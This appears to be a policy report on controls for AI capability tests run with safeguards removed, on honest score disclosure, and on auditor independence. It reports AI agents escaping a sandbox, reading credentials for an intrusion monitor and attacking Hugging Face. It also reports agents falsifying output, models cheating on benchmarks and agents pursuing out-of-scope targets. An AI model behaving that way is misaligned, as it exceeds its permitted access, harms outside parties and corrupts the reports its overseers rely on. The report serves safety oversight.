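| September | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training reached an outside chatbot |
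| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of honesty and staying within scope |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Anthropic announced its halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), a month after disclosing its incidents.

Most of these stops followed harm or a breach. The partial pause on 7 August was different because a test result triggered it, and Astra had not attacked anyone. But OpenAI made that decision when it was already under scrutiny, less than three weeks after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack.

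OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a company stopping before a model caused known harm. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company's view that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without the user's permission.

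OpenAI was under strong outside pressure by then. Florida had already sued it, and Australia's prime minister had just revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government website. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. According to thezvi, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal business one because the model would not have been good for users. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers still had a recent model to buy. The company also hoped to train later products from the same base model.

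Still, OpenAI gave up a planned release while Anthropic had a very strong competing model, which is the opposite of what the simplest version of the race argument would predict. The pauses suggest that companies can stop when the danger is visible and outsiders are watching, but they are weaker evidence about earlier decisions. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the July attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety. This claim is not yet proven, but it could be true even though OpenAI later showed restraint.

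None of the stops is a known case of a company using its own rules to refuse a safeguards-off run before any harm occurred. Such refusals may have gone unreported, since companies have little reason to announce tests they decided against. An auditor should ask for examples of runs that the company's reviewers refused, delayed or changed. If the company can't provide any, its approval process may be a formality.

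### The dismissed researchers

Staff need to be able to object without losing their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had been central to investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He says the company told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. In their letter, the researchers say Balesni had removed sensitive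 details from material before sharing it, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it described a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter covered. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for raising such concerns.

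The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company can have a valid rule on confidential information and enforce it more strictly against people who cause trouble. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI and METR signed an assessment agreement in November, which counts against that prediction but not against his account of why he lost his job.

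Whatever the reason, the dismissals could discourage others from speaking up. The Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a possible violation, but an employee who has seen colleagues escorted out without a written explanation may decide it is safer to say nothing. This matters especially for safeguards-off runs, because the first person to notice a problem is likely to be a researcher or an engineer on call.

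The three researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, among others. The committee can require information from OpenAI's leadership, so it could ask for the investigation file. It could then check whether the company had treated other employees the same way when they shared similar information with commercial partners.

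## Setting controls that make up for the missing safeguards

Reviewers can approve a safeguards-off run on the condition that other controls replace the safeguards the testers want to remove. Information security already has rules for judging such replacements, and most of them also work for AI tests.

### The payment-card criteria

NIST defines compensating controls as those an organisation uses in place of its standard security controls, and says they must provide "equivalent or comparable protection". The definition doesn't include criteria for deciding what is comparable. The PCI Security Standards Council gives more detailed criteria in an appendix to its *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which covers businesses that handle card data.

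Suppose a shop's till is too old to run the antivirus software that the standard requires. The shop could instead cut the till off from its other machines and let it run only approved programs. SecureTrust's *Compensating Control Requirements for PCI* lists the four criteria for such a replacement:

1. It meets the intent and rigour of the original requirement.
2. It gives a similar level of defence, enough to offset the risk that the requirement was meant to address.
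3. It goes beyond the standard's other requirements, so the shop can't count a firewall that it needed anyway.
4. It is proportionate to the extra risk of not meeting the original requirement.

The shop must also have a legitimate technical or business constraint that explains why it missed the requirement. It records the constraint on a form, which WithPCI's *Appendix C Compensating Controls Worksheet* reproduces. O'Connor and Bloomfield's *All About INFI*, a presentation for the council, rules out two common excuses, poor planning and convenience in pleasing customers. An assessor who helped design or implement a compensating control can't assess it, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*.

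### Applying the criteria to a model under test

The rule about reasons applies to AI tests with little change. The need to measure a model's full ability is a legitimate constraint, and it justifies turning off a classifier that would block every answer, but not the lack of chain-of-thought monitoring in July. That lack would probably count as poor planning under the payment-card rules.

The third criterion prevents a company from counting the same protection twice. If every research run already has a sandbox, the sandbox can't also count as the replacement for the classifiers. However, AI companies have no shared list of required controls, so reviewers have to compare the proposed test with the company's ordinary research runs to see which protections are extra.

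The first criterion is harder to apply because a safeguard can prevent harms that its designers didn't have in mind. Cyber classifiers on public products are mainly meant to stop customers from using the model for attacks, but they would probably have blocked many of the July agents' own attacks too. A company therefore can't assume that the classifiers need no replacement in an internal test just because nobody is misusing the model. Reviewers should consider every harm that the safeguard would prevent in that particular test.

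The biggest difference from payment cards is that an AI model, unlike an old till, may attack the controls or try to escape its network. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that monitored for intrusions. OpenAI now recommends additional compensating controls to protect the control systems.

A model can also learn to get past controls during training. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents had a message board and unauthorised internet access. After staff rebuilt the shared service, the model's agents found new ways to get both. The fact that a control contained an earlier version of a model is therefore weak evidence that it will contain the current one.

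### Why barriers should fail independently

How much protection a second barrier adds depends on whether it has the same weaknesses as the first. For example, if a sandbox and a network boundary each fail once in 100 runs, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same run once in 10,000 runs (1/100 × 1/100).

Now suppose both barriers rely on the same software, and a flaw in it defeats both once in 1,000 runs.

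| Cause of a double failure | Expected number in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Both barriers happen to fail separately | 1 |
| The shared flaw defeats both | 10 |
| Total | About 11 |

Making one barrier ten times more reliable would only reduce the total from about 11 to about 10.1. Removing the shared flaw would reduce it to 1. Adding a third barrier that doesn't use the software and fails independently once in 100 runs would reduce it to about 0.1.

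The shared software service in OpenAI's test environment was a weakness of this kind, because agents that took control of it could get past the network boundary.

The example probably understates the danger because it assumes a failure in one run has no effect on the others. The July agents shared their discoveries, so one agent's success could help hundreds more. A company that launches tens of thousands of agents should also expect to see failures that happen once in 10,000 runs.

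### Screening out broken and impossible tasks

Agents are less likely to look for forbidden routes if the permitted route can succeed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines for safer training recommend that both AI agents and people check the tasks for problems. Testers could check a benchmark the same way before running it.

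OpenAI could start by dropping the 198 ExploitGym tasks that its models had never solved, which dominated the agents' message board. Past OpenAI models would keep all their successes, but their percentage scores would rise because the number of tasks would fall from 898 to 700. OpenAI could recalculate the old scores to keep them comparable with new ones.

The disadvantage is that OpenAI would not notice if a new model could solve some of those tasks. That ability could be the clearest sign that the model had crossed a capability threshold. The list also covers only OpenAI's own tests, so another company's model may already have solved some of the tasks.

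Dropping them might not remove every impossible task either. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, which would be about 270 to 360. If they are right, at least 70 impossible tasks would remain.

Setting the 198 tasks aside would be better than deleting them. Experts could work out which ones have a solution, and testers could try those in a small, closely watched run. They would need to do this only if the main results did not settle the threshold decision.

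Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken, and is expanding the use of graders that reward this. Testers could let an agent end its attempt by reporting that the task is impossible. Some models would give up too soon, as Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have done on ExploitGym, so testers should retry a sample of the abandoned tasks.

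### Isolating the test from shared services

OpenAI removed the compromised service from its research test environment after the July attack. It now runs high-risk model code behind two separate sets of network controls, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster. These runs may not reach the internet even indirectly, although some can use a service that provides cached web pages. Testers can reduce the need for internet access by installing the necessary software before the agents start.

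OpenAI said in November that it also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape the new environment. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but passing the test doesn't prove there are none. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July too, and the agents still got out through flaws that nobody knew about.

Anthropic's test environment had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. A much simpler check, trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment before the first run, might have prevented the company's incidents. It takes minutes, and testers should repeat it whenever they change the set-up.

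### Keeping monitoring on and limiting run length

OpenAI now requires monitoring for every test that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors look for signs of trouble and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, an expense that a complete test budget would include.

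OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert is severe, responders then have another 30 minutes before they must pause the run. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after detection.

If an alert suggests that an agent is acting on an outside system, the run should stop automatically while someone investigates. A one-hour response would have been fast enough in July, because the agents took more than a day to get from their sandbox into Hugging Face's systems, but too slow for Claude Mythos 5's malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

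OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself, and no independent validation has appeared. A replay also can't test whether staff would act on the alert.

Investigators also need reliable records. Some of the July agents falsified parts of their own output, though OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors used. Its September guidelines recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, which would protect them from both agents and careless staff.

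Limits on run length are harder to set because, while they give agents less time to misbehave, they can also hide some of a model's ability. OpenAI's plan of action after the incident does not include any such limits.

Testers can reduce this problem by running the test in stages. They can start every task with a short time limit, check a sample of the records for signs of escape, and then extend the time only where more successes could change the decision. They should also limit how many agents run at once, so a problem in the first batch doesn't spread to thousands of others.

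### Stopping a run and approving a restart

Someone outside the product team should be able to stop a test without asking the people who want the result. At OpenAI, the responders who receive a severe alert can now end the test. The company is also working on a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds, and on clearer rules for who can approve a restart.

OpenAI's September guidelines propose stronger powers over training runs. Several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each run, and any of them could veto it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Some of them want the run to go ahead, but this matters less when each reviewer has a veto, because an eager research leader can't overrule a worried head of safety. It would still be a problem if the head of safety had reason to fear the consequences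 of using the veto.

The guidelines would also base senior managers' performance reviews partly on their safety work. This could reduce the pressure to neglect tasks that don't produce a score, as long as the company doesn't reward launches much more.

Whoever approves a restart needs good information as well as authority. OpenAI's leaders lacked that information on 7 July. A request to restart should explain what the agents did, why they did it and how the changes would stop them from doing the same thing another way. Someone who did not make the changes should then test them, in line with the payment-card rule on independence.

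Anthropic's halt to its external cyber evaluations was a sensible first response, but the tests will be no safer when they resume unless something else changes. A judge should ask whether Anthropic made real-time monitoring of the logs a condition for restarting. Anthropic also delayed work on new models by six weeks, but this shouldn't count as a response to the incidents. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, Anthropic said it made that decision independently of any security incidents.

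### Warning people outside the company

The last control is to warn anyone the agents might harm. OpenAI is deciding who will be responsible for these warnings under its new incident rules. It also publishes what it learns about affected outsiders in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. A public page is useful for accountability, but a company under attack needs a direct warning much sooner.

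OpenAI may have missed a chance to warn Hugging Face about six weeks before the July attack. On 26 May, agents in a separate training run used exposed login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the attack. But if staff had investigated the internet access they noticed around that time, they might have been able to tell Hugging Face that agents were using its customers' tokens.

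Before a run, testers can list the organisations that agents are most likely to target, with a contact for each. The list should include those that host the benchmark, the makers of any software the agents can reach, and the real owners of any web addresses in the tasks. The company should send a warning as soon as it confirms that agents have reached an outside system, even if it doesn't yet know why. A warning can limit the damage, but it can't replace a barrier that stops agents from reaching outside systems.

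### How the July run measures up

| Safeguard removed or missing | Replacement in place | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Sandbox and network boundary | Inadequate: both were ordinary parts of the research environment, and a shared service gave agents a way out |
| Part of the models' trained refusals | The remaining refusals and an instruction to use only the named flaw | Inadequate: many agents knew that the attack was out of scope and continued |
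| Product system prompt | A short, generic prompt | Inadequate: it gave much weaker protection, and OpenAI has not shown that the rule on staying within bounds had to go |
| Review of risky commands | Intrusion alerts from the security tool | Inadequate: an alert doesn't block a command |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | The same intrusion alerts | Partly adequate: they revealed the scanning on 27 June, but staff did not stop the run |

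Some of these verdicts are easier to reach in hindsight. At the beginning of May, a sandbox that OpenAI had tested might reasonably have looked like strong protection. But it was clear before the first run that OpenAI had added nothing beyond the usual research controls. The protection was also too weak for the risk, given the agents' unusually large reasoning budgets.

The repairs before the restart on 7 July addressed only the flaws that agents had already used. By then, OpenAI had evidence that agents would look for new flaws, so it needed a barrier that would still hold if they found one.

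### Safety cases

A safety case explains why a set of controls should be enough together, which a list of controls doesn't do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

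OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

A company could start its safety case for a safeguards-off run with the claim that the agents will not harm anyone outside the company. It would support this with two further claims, that the agents can't reach outside systems and that staff would stop them in time if they did. It would then give evidence for each claim and ask someone independent to look for mistakes.

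A written safety case would also help the company recognise when its approval is out of date. Agents reached the internet without permission on 26 May, which disproved the claim that they couldn't reach outside systems. With one in place, the staff who noticed would have had a specific reason to ask for the approval to be withdrawn. But the safety case would help only if someone kept checking it after the run began.

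OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge as models become more capable. The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they might not have applied to the July run, which was a capability evaluation. OpenAI could fix this by requiring a safety case for any high-risk test.

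Mowshowitz, writing on his blog thezvi, was not sure the plan would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, whose value will depend on whether reviewers ever reject one.

OpenAI has since proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. Under the proposal, reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would focus on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argues that common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind its rivals, but its proposal does not specify how they would be enforced.

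### What outsiders have checked

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings about the attack. CrowdStrike also helped identify changes to OpenAI's technology and procedures. If CrowdStrike helped design any of the new controls, the payment-card rule would prevent it from assessing them. METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents behaved, which helps in deciding what controls are needed, but they did not certify the controls OpenAI introduced afterwards.

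The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, as OpenAI said when it disclosed the incident. The committee is more independent than the research teams, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance. Neither its oversight nor CrowdStrike's work is a published, independent test of the new sandbox and monitoring.

Outsiders also lack information about the decisions that staff made. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. The lack of employ­ees' reasoning matters more, because OpenAI quoted many of the agents' thoughts in a blog post published the same day. Without knowing why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, outsiders can't tell whether the new 30-minute rule would have changed that decision.

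## Publishing scores so that removing safeguards earns nothing

Publication rules can change what a company earns from the result of a safeguards-off run, whereas better controls only make the run less dangerous. If a company advertises only the score of the product its customers get, a higher score from a test without safeguards brings in no extra sales. Safety staff can still use the higher score to decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

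### A safeguards-off score in a launch post

OpenAI's launch post of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a perfect score on ExploitBench near the top. Further down, OpenAI explains that it ran the test without production safeguards, and that the public version of the model refuses advanced work such as writing proof-of-concept exploits (demonstrations that an attack works). Most customers therefore couldn't buy the ability the post advertised. OpenAI planned to make more of that ability available through Daybreak in the following weeks.

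The test also had a safety purpose. Two days earlier, OpenAI had cited the same score as evidence that Astra was Critical for hacking. This shows how quickly a score from a threshold decision can end up in an advertisement, though it doesn't show why OpenAI ran its July tests. Under the proposed rule, the score would have stayed in the safety documents, and the launch post would have described what the public version could do for defenders, such as reviewing and patching code.

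The post's comparison table has a similar problem. It gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 30.4 per cent on ExploitGym, but according to a footnote, the score comes from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Testing both companies' models without safeguards is a fair way to compare their abilities. But a customer who misses the footnote may think the public Claude model will write exploits.

Daybreak and Mythos customers get fewer safeguards, so a company should be able to show them a score measured with the safeguards they will have. OpenAI labelled a chart this way on 1 September, noting that the results reflected Daybreak Blue access, a level meant for defenders, and not the default product. The company then gains nothing by removing more safeguards for the test than it removes for those customers. A publication rule can't stop it from profiting by selling a dangerous ability.

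### How scoring and software change a result

Other test conditions can change a score dramatically even when the safeguards stay the same. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR got three very different results from the same data:

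| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these results robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. A company choosing its own scoring rule could have advertised a figure 24 times the one from METR's usual method without running another test.

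Cheating is also a warning about safety. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR published this finding on 26 June, after OpenAI's communications and legal team approved the post. That day, agents in an ExploitGym run took over the shared service in OpenAI's research environment. Publishing the time horizon without the cheating rate would have left out the most useful warning in METR's results.

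Benchmark designers can score tests so that some kinds of misbehaviour bring no advantage. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an office-automation test in which a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks any of the set limits, however much of the work it completes.

The harness can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it has selected. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

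The Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own features. Comparing a result from one with a result from the other can be misleading. For example, OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the lower score came from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without mentioning this.

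OpenAI already knew how much the harness mattered. In July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which featured GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 7.8 per cent had also tripled, to about 23 per cent, Astra would still have been far ahead, but by a smaller margin. OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote, but TNW's mistake suggests that companies should put such conditions next to the score.

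None of these differences came from removing safeguards. METR changed only how it counted cheating, and ARC Prize changed only the harness. Safeguards can have an even larger effect, as when OpenAI's default filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym.

### Scoring a model with a fallback

The score of the product customers get is harder to define for Anthropic's Fable models, because a weaker model can answer when a classifier flags a request about a subject such as hacking or biology. This is called fallback. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines several benchmarks into one index, tested Fable 5 before release with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. It included the Opus answers in Fable's score of 64.9 and reported fallback on about 8 per cent of tasks.

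That share depends on the test. It was 9 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but Artificial Analysis found 2 per cent on a test of office work. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing no fallback in more than 95 per cent of customer sessions. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback produced about 4 per cent of the output tokens. That isn't directly comparable with 8 per cent of tasks, because some tasks need much longer answers.

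A blended score is fair to customers who use the fallback, but not everyone did. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they turned fallback on. Vals AI, another testing company, published scores for both situations:

| Vals AI test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
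|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, but its overall score barely changed. A biologist choosing a model would need to see the science result.

Testers can also separate the tasks by which model did the work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6 per cent on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The gap isn't a reliable measure of how much the safeguards lower the pass rate, because the diverted tasks may have been harder.

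The most useful disclosure includes the blended score, the share of tasks that used fallback, and the score with refusals counted as failures. It also helps to label models that were tested with fallback enabled. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* puts "Default Fallback" in Fable's name but not in Opus 5's, even though Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that the launch tests had fallback enabled.

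Readers also need to know the benchmark version. Opus 5 scored 61 on the index at launch, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* later gave it 44. Artificial Analysis has revised the index since launch, so the drop is not evidence that the model got worse.

### Safeguards in OpenAI's system card

In Astra's system card, the company's published account of the model's safety tests, OpenAI states which protections were on for several groups of tests. It tested responses to harmful requests without system-level safeguards, to see how the model itself behaved. It kept the protections for under-18s on when it tested how well Astra met OpenAI's standards for teenagers. It tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, on the main model without the production classifiers.

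This is much more useful than one general note about safeguards, because readers can tell whether a score describes the model alone or the model with its protections. The card also has a dated change log. One entry records that OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, after finding a mistake in the test configuration.

OpenAI's September posts are less clear about a test that uses decoy targets to see whether a model stays within its assigned ExploitGym task. On 1 September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone after the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, but the launch post two days later gave 48 per cent. Both posts gave zero per cent for Astra. OpenAI may have revised the test or counted something different, but readers can't tell which. The 1 September post does disclose that the safeguards were in observation-only mode, which let OpenAI measure the behaviour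 without switching them off completely.

### A disclosure template

A company could publish the following details beside every score. The table fills them in for Astra's 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, using OpenAI's launch post except where the system card or the 1 September post is given as the source.

| Item | What OpenAI disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra | The exact version tested |
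| Benchmark version | ExploitGym | The number of tasks |
| Safeguards off | "Production safeguards" | A list of them |
| Safeguards on | The system card describes monitoring of all internal Astra work that uses tools | The monitoring and containment for this run |
| Harness | Nothing specific to this test | Its name and settings |
| Computing budget | The best result at any effort level, with no six-hour limit | Token limits and attempts per task |
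| Treatment of cheating | Nothing | Whether an attack had to use the assigned flaw |
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Nothing |
| Who paid | Nothing | The payer, presumably OpenAI |
| Threshold decision | The 1 September post cites benchmarks as evidence for the Critical rating | Whether this score was part of that evidence |
| Score of the public product | The public version refuses to write exploits | The score, probably close to zero |

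The most serious gap is in how cheating is treated. OpenAI's July scorer didn't check how agents captured their flags. Unless OpenAI now checks this, outsiders can't safely compare Astra's result with the published ones.

The number of tasks matters too. A score of 42.4 per cent would mean about 381 successes on the original 898 tasks, but only about 297 if OpenAI had dropped the 198 that its models had never solved.

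Another result in the same post shows why the template should include the budget. On a newer version of ExploitBench with 20 recent flaws, the table gives Astra 39 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5 per cent. According to a footnote, a 300-turn limit had lowered Sol's score, and Sol reached 11.5 per cent at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. With that correction, Astra's score is a little over three times Sol's instead of seven times.

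OpenAI must already have most of the missing information, so completing the template would take little work. Some containment details could help an attacker, but the company could share those confidentially with an outside assessor.

### Possible side effects

Criminals could use a published safeguards-off score to choose which model to steal or jailbreak, but they can't learn how to attack anything from a percentage, and they can already see from a Critical rating that the model is dangerous. The score could also bring the company publicity, which is harder to prevent because journalists can copy a striking number from a system card as easily as from a launch post. The company can limit this publicity by publishing the score beside the threshold decision, without ranking it against competitors.

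Withholding the score would be worse because it would hide the risk from people who need to prepare for it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had already led Epoch to expect that frontier models with safeguards disabled could carry out such an attack. Epoch wrote this the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so hindsight may have shaped the claim, but Epoch could point to results from several independent benchmarks.

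Those results showed what the models could do, not whether they would do it. The UK's AISI had also described a model that was accidentally given an impossible cyber task and tried to get into the test infrastructure. That was a more specific warning of what happened in July than any benchmark score. Companies should therefore report any serious misbehaviour during a test when they publish the result.

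Scores can also help defenders estimate how much time they have before open models catch up. AISI and Irregular judged that GLM 5.2, an openly available model, had cyber abilities between those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came out four to seven months earlier. Epoch cautions that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were such large advances that open models may not catch up with them as quickly.

A stronger objection is that advertising only product scores could reward companies for weakening their products' safeguards. Fable 5's fall to 94th place shows how far strict classifiers can lower a product's ranking on a specialist test. Some pressure to loosen them is good, since refusing ordinary science questions makes a product less useful and probably prevents little harm. But a public product that scores well on ExploitGym will write exploits for almost anyone.

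Companies should therefore leave tests of dangerous abilities out of their public product rankings. They should publish a measure of how well their safeguards work alongside their other product scores. OpenAI, for example, reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that weakened its refusals to gain a few points on other tests would then have to publish a worse safeguard score. To compare companies, an outsider would have to run the same jailbreak test on each company's models.

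A product score can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time. A company could launch with loose classifiers, advertise the score and then tighten them. Each product score should therefore carry a date, and the company should retest the product after any major change to its safeguards.

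## Choosing outside assessors and checking their independence

A company can fill in a disclosure template incorrectly or leave something out, so readers need someone they trust to check it. An outside assessor isn't automatically independent, because the company may choose the assessor, pay for the work and decide what the public can read. A large experiment in India shows how much these terms can change what an auditor reports.

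### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether auditors would report more honestly under different terms. They worked with the regulator for two years and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions.

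Half the factories, chosen at random, got a new system with four changes:

1. A random draw decided which auditor each factory had to use.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the cost of the measurements and a modest profit.
3. A technical agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning the factory.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

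The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the agency made surprise visits to a sample of those factories too, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with real pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit, many of them just below it. The gap between reported and actual pollution was especially wide for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7 per cent of factories over the particulate limit when 59 per cent were.

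The new terms reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, which would leave about 6 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests the improvement came from the terms, not from a better choice of auditors.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations under the new system, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest sites. The owners of those sites had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

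The old audit system already had strict rules on paper. An audit team could cover at most 15 factories a year, an audit firm could not stay with one factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But many audits sold for less than the cost of taking all the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all. A board member reviewing an AI assessment should therefore check who pays the assessor and who re-checks the work before relying on a code of conduct.

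### Differences between factories and AI companies

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so their experiment can't show how much each one helped. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped separately from the other changes. An AI company that copied only one change, such as paying assessors through a neutral pool, could not count on the same result.

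A pollution reading is also easier to re-check than an AI assessment. A second team can measure the same chimney, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a company's containment was adequate. Re-checks are most useful for factual findings, such as whether a classifier was on or how many agents reached the internet.

Re-checks also work better when each assessor does many audits. Suppose an assessor slants ten reports in a company's favour and each report has a 20 per cent chance of a re-check. The chance that at least one gets a re-check is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. With only three such reports, it falls to 49 per cent, and restoring it to 89 per cent would require re-checking about half of the assessor's reports. Few organisations assess frontier AI companies and each does only a few assessments, so a second assessor should re-check a much larger share of the work than the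 agency did in Gujarat.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. An honest report on an AI company will have less effect unless it reaches someone with comparable power who is willing to use it.

Some AI assessors refuse payment from the companies they assess, which removes one of the problems in Gujarat. They still need the company's permission to study its unreleased models, so a company could reward a favorable report with more access.

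### What credit ratings add

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, though some agencies charge investors instead. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

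This suggests that the prospect of future business can influence a judgement even if the fee for the current job doesn't depend on the result. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and that no payment depends on what they find. That rule is necessary, but assessors can still hope for another contract.

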